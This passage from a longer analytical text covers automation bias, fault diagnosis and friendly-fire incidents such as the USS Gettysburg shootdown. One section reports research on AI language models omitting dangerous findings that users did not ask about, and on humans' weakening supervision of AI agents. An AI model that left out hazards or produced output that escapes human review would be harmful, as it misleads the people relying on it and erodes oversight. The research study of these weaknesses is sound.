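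Trainers could therefore show operators some wrong diagnoses before they rely on the aid, but the type of error matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained one group with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. They warned another group that the aid might fail, but it never did during that group's training. When the aid failed to report a fault in the later test, 80% of the people who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. The two groups did about equally well at the next unreported fault, apparently because everyone had now experienced one.

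Seeing the aid miss faults did not help people catch its wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test the aid misdiagnosed a fault, and 74% of participants followed it, about the same number in each group. Most had not checked the diagnosis properly. While the aid was still working, those who later followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at about half of the relevant readings, and those who caught the mistake had looked at 89%.

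An earlier experiment by members of the same team found the reverse. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Experiencing each kind of failure improved the matching kind of checking. A crew that has practised only with a dead display may therefore be no better prepared for a wrong diagnosis.

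The share of people who followed their first wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 74% across these experiments. The groups were small, and the training and aids differed. The better-supported finding is that a substantial minority, and sometimes a majority, of trained people will accept a wrong diagnosis that they have the means to disprove.

### Trust across several aids

Operators of layered automation usually have more than one aid. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in how often they were right. An unreliable aid lowered people's trust in a reliable one beside it, so people were not judging each aid separately.

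With two gauges, one bad aid is half the system, so this result might not apply to a larger one. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes follow-up experiments with four and eight gauges. Distrust still spread when only one of eight aids was unreliable, and it spread more when that aid gave false alarms than when it missed problems.

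Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight. Those whose flight included oxygen masks dropping by mistake reported less trust in the autopilot, flaps and landing gear than those whose flight had no such failure. In a second survey, a faulty low-fuel light in an imagined rental car lowered trust in features such as the brakes and cruise control. People may not behave as they say they would, but the earlier experiments measured behaviour.

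Some of this distrust is reasonable. A rental company that missed a faulty warning light may also have missed faulty brakes. In a weapon system, two aids that use the same sensor or software can fail together, so an error by one is a reason to doubt the other. If the aids have nothing in common, the operator doesn't benefit from distrusting one because the other erred. Operators often can't tell which case applies because their screens rarely show what the aids share.

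The AutoCAMS results show that distrust doesn't always spread. People who had seen the aid miss faults watched for faults it had missed, but checked the same aid's diagnoses no more than before. These results may differ from those for the gauges because raising an alarm and naming a fault are visibly different jobs, whereas the gauges all had the same kind of aid.

How a system presents its components also seems to affect whether a fault in one lowers trust in the others. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested 82 people with a multi-component automated system. A fault in one component lowered trust in all of them when a single assistant represented them, but only in the faulty one when each had its own assistant. Experience may also help people judge components separately. According to PsyPost's *study on fighter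 pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, experienced fighter pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones in the same group.

Given these findings, adding a mediocre fault-finder to a good system is risky. An F-35 technician who has investigated dozens of false fault reports may distrust a new diagnostic tool before using it, or stop believing older warnings that were usually right. Combining every aid's output on one screen saves the technician from looking in several places, but could make a bad aid harder to identify.

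### What a second checker adds

If one fault-finder can be wrong, designers may add another to check it. As with redundant sensors, the benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. The share that both miss is

0.10 × q

where q is the chance that the second checker misses a fault that the first has already missed.

| How the two checkers are related | q | Faults that both miss |
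|---|---|---|
| Their errors are independent | 10% | 1% |
| They share some weaknesses | 40% | 4% |
| They fail on the same cases | 100% | 10% |

Two programs that read the same faulty sensor could easily come close to the last row, however different their software is.

A person who checks an automated diagnosis is a second checker too. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 7% of people without an aid got the extra fault wrong. If the aid's users had judged independently, about 7% of them should have got it wrong too, but 43% did. At these rates, an aid that misdiagnoses 10% of faults would lead to a wrong repair order for 4.3% of faults instead of 0.7%. Seeing the aid's answer first made the human check much less effective. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one fault and a few dozen people, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

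Checkers may also put in less effort when they know about each other, which Sagan called "social shirking" when he described it among guards. If each missed 20% of faults as a result, together they would miss 4% even if their errors were independent. This is still better than one careful checker, but four times the 1% the designers expected.

Independent checkers create more work when they disagree. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, exactly one will report the fault in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of cases, and somebody then has to decide which is right. This disagreement is a useful prompt to run another test when the aircraft is in a hangar, but it gives an operator with 30 seconds to decide another diagnosis to make. Two checkers that always agree avoid this work, but the second never catches a fault that the first has missed.

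### AI models as fault-finders and checkers

An AI language model can read maintenance records, manuals and newsletters as well as fault codes, so it could connect clues that a conventional fault-finder would never receive. It could also check the conclusions of other automation. But it may answer the question it receives and leave out something more important.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written radiology cases. Each described a lung nodule (a small growth) and a dangerous finding that the user had not asked about, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. When Shin asked for all the important findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude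 Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

Newer models have since replaced these four, so the percentages don't show how the best current systems perform. Even in Shin's study, the effect varied from minimal to complete across seven models, and one flagship model reliably reported the dangers despite the narrow request. The models left out fewer hazards in a set of driving cases, where the hazards were more obvious.

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. This is convincing for another of Shin's tests, where the four models were told to report the nodule and mention nothing else, and left out every dangerous finding. It is less convincing for the detailed work-up, because a doctor who asks about a nodule would still want to know that the patient might die of something else. Shin also points out that people make the same mistake. In one study, 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of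 iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

The people on the Eielson call had a similarly narrow question. If they had asked such a model how to straighten a nose wheel, they might have received a good answer that didn't mention the main-gear sensors.

Shin also tested a remedy, a separate AI critic that looked for anything important. It recovered every omitted finding in 24 cases. In terms of the two-checker calculation, asking the critic an open question made it less likely to repeat the first model's omissions. The result is promising, but a critic that misses about one omission in ten could also get a perfect score on 24 cases. Radiology reports also differ from equipment faults, because the text given to the models already contained the dangerous finding, whereas at Eielson no single person or document had all the clues.

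Even with a critic, a person usually still has to approve the result. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors who received wrong advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice, whether the advice was labelled as an AI system's or a colleague's. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to accept advice. If so, telling operators to treat an AI system like a human colleague would not protect them from it.

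In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents face a harder version of this problem. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. When separate agents plan, act and evaluate the results, information can also get lost between them before a person sees any output. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code which passes its tests is correct.

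Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising AI weakens the skills that supervision needs. Their position paper does not measure this in people who diagnose equipment. The AutoCAMS results support the argument only in part. When Manzey and colleagues removed the aid in the last block, people diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Those whose aid had also carried out the repairs were slightly worse at controlling the system by hand, while the other groups had improved. But these people had used the aid for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of skill could be greater in real work.

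## Diagnosing faults during an air-defence engagement

People in the AutoCAMS experiments could spend an extra half-minute on a doubtful diagnosis with little consequence, but an air-defence crew may not have that long. The crew must detect an object, work out whether something is wrong with the data about it, decide what to do and act before the last useful moment to fire. Detection and launch take a roughly fixed time, so the crew must diagnose and decide in whatever time remains.

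Tight coupling also means that a missile crew that runs out of time to find a fault has to act on its best guess so far, while a technician could resume the search in the morning. Once a missile is in the air, the crew has only its flight time to correct a mistake.

### The time budget

Suppose a ship detects an incoming missile at distance D and wants to destroy it no closer than distance K. If the missile flies at speed v and the ship's interceptor averages speed w, the last useful launch comes

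(D − K)/v − K/w

after detection. The first part is the time the incoming missile takes to reach K. The second is the time the interceptor needs to get there.

The curve of the earth limits D when the missile flies low. A radar can see a missile up to about 1.23 × (√a + √b) nautical miles away, where a and b are the heights of the antenna and the missile in feet. With the antenna at 64 feet and the missile at 36, that is 1.23 × (8 + 6), or about 17 nautical miles. A radar aircraft can see much further. In December 2024, on the night the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet, an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft reported three possible cruise missiles at 175 nautical miles (Shukla, 2026, *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, based on the Navy's redacted investigation).

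The table compares these two distances. For illustration, the incoming missile flies at 480 knots (8 nautical miles a minute), the interceptor averages 30 nautical miles a minute, and K is 4 nautical miles.

| | Detected at 17 nautical miles | Detected at 175 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the last useful launch | 91 s | 21 min 14 s |
| Left for diagnosis and decision, if tracking, reporting and launching take 45 s | 46 s | 20 min 29 s |
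| Left if the ship also wants time for a second shot | 23 s | 20 min 6 s |

The last row allows ten seconds to see whether the first interceptor has missed. Keeping a second shot in reserve is prudent, but in the late-detection case it halves the time for diagnosis from 46 seconds to 23. Forty-six seconds might be enough for two short radio calls, and 23 seconds for one. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks in the Red Sea had at times left sailors only seconds to decide.

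The radar aircraft and its data link give the ship about 20 extra minutes, which is a strong reason to add a network layer. But if the link fails, the crew loses both the distant tracks and most of the time available for diagnosing the fault.

### Faults in a shared air picture

When ships and aircraft share tracks over a data link, normally only one unit reports each object, to avoid duplicates, and the others display its report. If that unit attaches the wrong label, the error appears on every screen. An officer who calls a neighbouring ship and hears that it also shows the track as hostile may mistake this for independent confirmation, when both ships are displaying the same report.

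To check the label, the officer needs someone who has identified the object another way, such as a controller talking to the pilot. Disconnecting the link would show which labels came from outside, but it would also remove the good tracks, so nobody is likely to try it during an attack.

Missing information can be even harder to trace. Link 16, the main data link of US and allied forces, also carries each aircraft's report of its own position and identity. If that report doesn't arrive, the aircraft stays on the screen as a radar track with no identity. The fault might be in the aircraft's transmitter, the ship's receiver or the software that matches reports to tracks. If the fault is on the ship, the pilot has no sign of it and will assume that everyone sees the aircraft as friendly.

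The Gettysburg's main problem was missing information. Other units had enough information to contradict its label, so the units did not falsely agree, as they can when they share a bad track.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

The Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It used Aegis, a combat system that automates much of the work between detecting a target by radar and launching a missile at it. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the ship fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other.

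The Navy released a 152-page command investigation in December 2025, with many of its conclusions redacted. The sequence below combines Shukla's chronology with the one in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Times are in UTC.

| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:11 | An E-2D takes off and starts the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft |
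| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | Aircraft take off to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report releasing their weapons. The E-2D tracks eight more threats, and some of the strike aircraft switch to air defence |
| 21:09 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile |
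| 21:51 | The strike aircraft are back on the carrier. Two defensive patrols, the tankers and the E-2D remain in the air |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | It announces an engagement by radio and fires the first missile |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires the second missile |
| 23:25 | The strike group's lawyer sees friendly symbols on a track previously labelled as a missile. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
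| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

Air Force Times puts both launches between 23:25 and 23:26, about a minute later than Shukla does. In either account, the crew had less than three minutes between detecting the tracks and firing the first missile, and possibly less than one.

The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch but assumed the target was a drone or cruise missile. They realised they were the target only when the missile turned towards them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind, about a minute's flight. Its crew had seen the first missile explode, so they immediately understood what the next launch meant and turned on their afterburners. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft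 lengths behind them.

The Gettysburg's crew again mistook a friendly fighter for an incoming missile 40 seconds after the first launch, because nothing had yet corrected their first diagnosis. They also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

### Known faults and an uninformed watch

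The ship's IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes watchstanders' descriptions of the faults from the investigation. Sometimes the display showed stale IFF data or did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted form that only friendly units can answer. At other times, replies did not match the CEC tracks, or IFF tracks moved in spirals. An experienced operator might recognise a spiral as false at once, but a missing Mode 5 reply is much harder to recognise as a fault because a hostile missile would also show no reply.

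Shukla reports that the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day in the week before the shootdown. IFF failed another five times in the five hours before it. Each time, the crew reset it without reporting the failure to the strike group, although the group's standing orders called for fully working IFF on every US ship. As with the F-35's mission systems, a reset restored the function, and people elsewhere had no reason to doubt it.

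The watch in the Gettysburg's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The fault was the most important thing for them to learn, and it was already in the logbook. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn what the process had been doing. The table separates what somebody knew beforehand from what the watch had to recognise when the tracks appeared.

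| Problem | Known beforehand | What the watch had to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Its performance had declined for weeks, and it had been down for about three hours that evening | A friendly aircraft might appear without an identity even after the link came back |
| IFF | The crew had logged and reset repeated failures | A missing reply might be the ship's fault |
| The ship's radar | The crew had reduced its coverage to land a helicopter | A track that looked new might be an aircraft that had been flying nearby for some time |
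| The E-2D's radar | It had problems, though it is unclear who on the cruiser knew | The radar aircraft might be unable to settle the question |
| Exchange of data with other units | The Navy had found "significant degradation" early in the deployment | Several sources of identity might be unreliable together |

Business Insider reports that the "significant degradation" affected identification, track reporting and weapons coordination. By then, finding the defective part was a job for technicians and programmers. The watch needed to know only that a friendly jet might not be identified as friendly on this ship. That would have been very hard to work out from nothing in a minute or two, but easier to remember from a briefing.

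The reduced radar coverage may have left the crew little time to track the jets before the engagements. By the horizon formula, a radar at 64 feet could detect an aircraft at 2,000 feet from about 65 nautical miles away, or 13 minutes' flight at 300 knots. In that time, a crew can see where the aircraft came from and compare its route with the plan. TWZ reports that coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the engagements, so the jets could have appeared suddenly, much as a low-flying missile would. They were also descending towards the carrier.

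Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, before the Navy released its findings. He wrote that one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage, and that the crew labelled the jet a missile when they detected it again. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of by voice, and the report got stuck in the computer. By his account, the same Aegis software also delayed IFF replies and the positions that aircraft reported over Link 16, and nobody had told the crew about these defects.

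If Eyer is right, this was a common-cause failure, because three seemingly independent sources of identification all passed through one program. He also says that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before every launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. That check would have been of little use if the reply got stuck before reaching the software that needed it. However, Eyer relied on unnamed sources. The published findings list problems with IFF, CEC and Link 16 position reports but don't establish that one defect caused them all.

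According to TWZ, a Navy surface officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board", which weakens any explanation based only on one badly run ship. But more than 30 US warships had fought in the region, and Business Insider calls the Gettysburg's mistake the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. A software problem found on many ships can't by itself explain why the Gettysburg fired. The Navy has since paid for repairs and set up new training.

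A fault can prevent harm. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired missiles at a US Reaper drone, but they did not reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### How much a missing reply proves

A missing IFF reply is strong evidence that a track is hostile only if the equipment works. Suppose that, before checking IFF, a crew thinks a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a hostile missile. A missile never gives a friendly reply.

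| How often the ship displays a friendly jet's reply | Chance that a track with no reply is friendly |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 1% |
| 50% of the time | 33% |
| Never | 50% |

A crew that believes its IFF is working will treat a missing reply as near proof that the track is a missile. If the IFF works only half the time, one in three tracks that don't reply would be friendly. The screen looks the same whether the IFF is working or faulty, so the crew can judge what a missing reply means only if it knows the state of the equipment.

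The initial estimate of whether a track is friendly also matters. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times. If they therefore gave a track only a 10% chance of being friendly, a missing reply from an IFF system that worked half the time would still lower that estimate to about 5%. Knowing about the IFF fault might therefore not have been enough to save the jet. The watch also needed to know that tankers and defensive patrols were still in the air.

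A captain who had to decide at once might fire even with a one-in-three chance of hitting a friendly jet, because a missile that reached the carrier could kill far more people than the two aboard the jet. Knowing about the fault is useful mainly because it gives the crew a reason to spend the remaining seconds on another check, such as asking the carrier which aircraft it was about to land.

### Whether the decision to fire was wrong

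The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that his earlier decisions and others beyond his control had constrained him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover.

The phrase "available to him" favours the investigators' case because it covers the logbook and the flight plan as well as whatever people told the captain in the last minute. An Army board had judged the Patriot tactical director of 2003 in a similar way, relying partly on hindsight. The case against the Gettysburg's captain is stronger because much of the information he lacked was about his own ship and had accumulated over weeks. He could have required the crew to report IFF failures and brief each new watch on them, which would not have depended on quick thinking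 at 23:23.

Poor preparation with the rest of the strike group left the crew with a bad starting estimate. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser took no part in planning the strike. Shukla writes that its crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and that these did not include the plan for the defensive fighters. Members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

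The investigators also blamed people outside the cruiser. They found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to give "forceful backup", which means speaking up until somebody acts. Task & Purpose reports that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The strike group worked under "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior objects. This saves time, but a superior who is still trying to understand the situation has in effect approved the action.

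The staff had almost no time to object between the radio announcement and the first launch, so they would have had to challenge the label earlier. In the roughly 40 seconds before the second launch, it was possible but difficult for somebody to connect a track number with a jet on approach and get through on a busy radio circuit. Time pressure is a much weaker explanation for why nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes, when the Gettysburg might still have fired at the third aircraft.

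Controllers on the carrier directed the fighters, while the cruiser's crew handled missile defence. Shukla thinks known faults in IFF and data links should have led to tighter central control. His argument is reasonable, but it faces the conflict Perrow described, because the carrier's controllers knew where the jets were, while the cruiser's crew knew, or could have known, that their equipment was failing. Moving the decision to the carrier would have helped only if the cruiser's crew had also reported the faults.

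The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a narrower explanation. It cites too little joint training, a lack of backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and does not mention IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed. This is hard to reconcile with the investigation, which cites the ship's deficient IFF, CEC and Link 16 when explaining why the decision was wrong. Training and equipment both contributed, because the crew's poor grasp of the plan gave them the wrong expectation and the faulty equipment did not correct it.

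### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and launched its missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data recorded by Aegis.

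The recorded data were largely correct. They showed an airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and transmitting a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their displays.

In 1988, the Vincennes crew could have discovered their mistake by checking the altitude again. In 2024, the Gettysburg crew would probably have seen the same unidentified tracks if they had checked the screen again, because the information needed to identify them was missing. They needed to doubt the equipment or ask someone with a different source. Telling operators to trust their displays might have helped on the Vincennes but done harm on the Gettysburg.

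The design of the Vincennes's system made its data easier to misread. Its large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a smaller screen to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Later analysts pointed out that the data link had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US aircraft that was descending far away. Both tracks were accurate, but anyone who asked about the old number may have received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft.

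The friendly-fire losses of the 2026 war with Iran do not yet help distinguish bad data from misread data. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three F-15Es in March to Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* later relayed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes a preliminary assessment that another US aircraft had incorrectly targeted the F-16 lost on 4 December. These early accounts identify neither a system fault nor an overloaded operator.

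## Which remedies work

The US military changed equipment, procedures and training after the McCain, Patriot and Gettysburg accidents. Most of the evidence on whether these changes work is indirect, because such accidents are too rare for a before-and-after count to show much.

### Simpler controls

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with touch-screen controls. Sailors had overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls in a fleet survey, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, the Navy's programme executive for ships, said the service had made the helm controls "just overly complex". No Navy specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had considerable freedom to add new technology.

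Levers make mismatched shafts easier to notice, but they do not show which station controls the steering. For that problem, the NTSB recommended keeping more automation. It wanted destroyers to stay in computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, because the backup manual mode lacked the safeguard against accidental transfers. Unlike the touch-screen throttles, which had given sailors a hidden setting to remember, assisted steering could catch their mistakes.

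The refit has been slow, and it adds equipment while simplifying the controls. The levers complement the touch screens and need new software, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*. The Navy planned the first installation for summer 2020, but Sullivan (2023) reports in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* that crew members from two destroyers were still training for the change in November 2022. Until the refit is finished, a sailor who changes ships may have to learn different controls. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, then the Navy's chief engineer, also wanted each reading, such as the heading, to appear in the same place on every screen, which should cost much less than new hardware.

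The survey measured which controls sailors preferred, not how many errors they made, and people often prefer the controls they learned first. The McCain accident is a better argument for levers, because nobody noticed the mismatch in time.

### Showing how hard the automation is working

A display can counter masking by showing how much correction the automation has left. If the autopilot is applying a correction d and its limit is L, the remaining share is

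(L − d)/L

On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot could turn the control wheel no more than 22.9 degrees. It had 69% of that correction left at 10:12:30, 13% at 10:13:10 and none at 10:13:43, while the bank angle stayed at two or three degrees. A warning when 13% was left would have come 83 seconds before the bank reached 23 degrees.

Better feedback helped in a 1999 simulator study by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter. Flight instructors noticed more of the automation's unexpected changes, and noticed them sooner, when a wrist device vibrated than when only the visual display changed. Vibration helps because it doesn't compete for visual attention. But extra information can do harm, as the workload warnings did in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

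A similar display could have helped the Gettysburg's crew. A crew usually knows about some friendly aircraft from other sources, such as radio contact, so the ship's software could show what share of them have an IFF reply on the screen. If eight known friendly aircraft were airborne and only four had replies, the crew would see "50%" and know that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The display would work without a diagnosis of the fault, but it would need a reliable list of friendly aircraft, which the Gettysburg's watch did not have.

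### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is one added layer that works. It takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a tight turn. Air Force Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

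The F-16 had six different warning systems before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and pilots ignored or switched off systems that sounded too early.

The difficulty was partly that altitude is a poor trigger. An alarm set at 1,000 feet would sound constantly for a pilot flying level at 500 feet, but would give a pilot descending at 1,000 feet per second only one second before impact. Auto GCAS uses time instead. It finds the aircraft's position by satellite and inertial navigation, looks up the terrain ahead on a stored map, and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). When that path is about to touch the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

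The designers based the system's timing on flights in which test pilots flew towards the ground at many angles, pulled up when they reached their own limit, and rated their anxiety. The pilots did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of the last moment to pull up. The designers therefore made the system act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely overrides one who is still in control.

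The designers also ranked three requirements, which Shapiro lists in *Point of Recovery*: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means that the system must not exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second means that it must stay out of the way during low flying, ground attack and close formation. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off if it endangers or obstructs them, and it then can't protect them.

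In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. With no failures in n trials, the highest plausible failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. If the recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true rate is therefore probably below 3/1,670, or about 0.2%. Test dives never quite match real emergencies, so the real rate could be higher.

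By the latest count, Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave those figures when announcing a sale to Israel, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) adds three F-22s, although the Air Force chose a simpler version of the system for that aircraft, one that recovers at a preset altitude. On any of these counts, the system has saved more than the 10 lives the Air Force once expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

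These saves are unusually good evidence because the head-up display recording can show what the pilot was doing. In one case, a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his aircraft fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor saw the aircraft recover but did not know why until they watched the recording. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is less certain because it appears to be an estimate from past accidents, not a success rate in service.

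In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The lack of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training, and two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display that move towards each other as the ground gets closer. They could see when the system was about to act and knew what it would do.

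A broad decision aid is much harder to supervise than Auto GCAS. Its advice changes with the situation, and the operator has to check it while doing other work, whereas Auto GCAS gives the pilot no advice to assess. Auto GCAS also handles an easier problem than an air-defence crew does, because it doesn't have to distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. A mistaken pull-up may spoil an attack run, which is less serious than shooting down a friendly aircraft and killing its crew.

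Auto GCAS also has risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might trust it too much and use the marks to fly closer to the ground. The director of the F-35 tests said pilots should fly as if the system were not there, according to AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*. Adding a similar system to prevent mid-air collisions creates a new interaction, because pulling up from the ground could put the aircraft in another's path. The mid-air system has nine possible manoeuvres, including pushing the nose down, so engineers had to work out how to prioritise conflicting commands.

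The Navy and Marine Corps are now adopting the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The Marine Corps planned to field a version on its older F/A-18 Hornets in early 2026, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. In Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System*, a former Super Hornet programme manager said that installing it would not be difficult but that testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground".

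### Training with unfamiliar faults

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change after 2003 was to accept that Patriot is not always right. Trainees now practise handling incidents like the two shootdowns and learn how to query the system about a doubtful track. But the Army mostly added this material to its existing courses. As of 2017, it had not lengthened training by much, and soldiers still left hands-on jobs before they became truly proficient.

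In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make errors like those of 2003, especially when unexpected events put them in situations they had not trained for. This is the most direct evidence on how well the new training worked. It suggests that crews learned to handle the incidents they had practised but were less able to deal with new ones. It does not show how often they erred or how much worse they would have done without the training.

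Hawley proposes long, hands-on practice with "tough cases" instead of the "rote drills" that the Army's board had criticised. The AutoCAMS experiments support this, but practice with one kind of failure did not prepare people for another. A missile crew would therefore need practice with wrong labels, missing labels and stale data, among other faults. The main difficulty is time, because crews need longer courses and longer postings, and the Army reassigns people for reasons that have little to do with Patriot.

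After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, officials told TWZ. Software repair is a strong remedy for a known defect. One correction to the IFF problem can help all of the many ships it affected, even when the watch is tired or badly briefed. But it doesn't fix undiscovered defects, so the Navy still needs well-trained crews. The spending and training figures don't measure whether crews now identify aircraft more accurately. Requiring each watch to tell the next one which equipment is failing would cost almost nothing.

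### Testing with injected faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the equipment and the crew respond. Unlike an accident investigator, the tester knows the correct diagnosis in advance and can repeat the test.

Testers can't try every combination of faults and operating modes. A system with 20 parts has 20 possible single faults and 190 possible pairs. At half an hour per test, the single faults take 10 hours and the pairs take 95. If the system has five modes, testing every pair in every mode takes 475 hours. A sensible test plan would cover all the single faults, then pairs of parts that share a sensor, a power supply or software, because those are the most likely to fail together.

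It also takes many trials to show that crews are reliable. To be 95% confident that crews miss a certain fault less than 10% of the time, testers would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A few exercises can reveal a serious weakness but can't show that it has been fixed. Crews should not know which exercise contains the fault, or they will watch more closely than usual.

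In the Marine Corps' tests of its ground-collision system, pilots first made 32 flights to check how the system responded to different dives. They made another 16 to look for false warnings and unwanted recoveries over desert and mountains, and a final 16 with realistic manoeuvres such as low strafing runs. They found only minor anomalies. The search for unwanted activations was thorough, but it tested unusual flying more than broken sensors.

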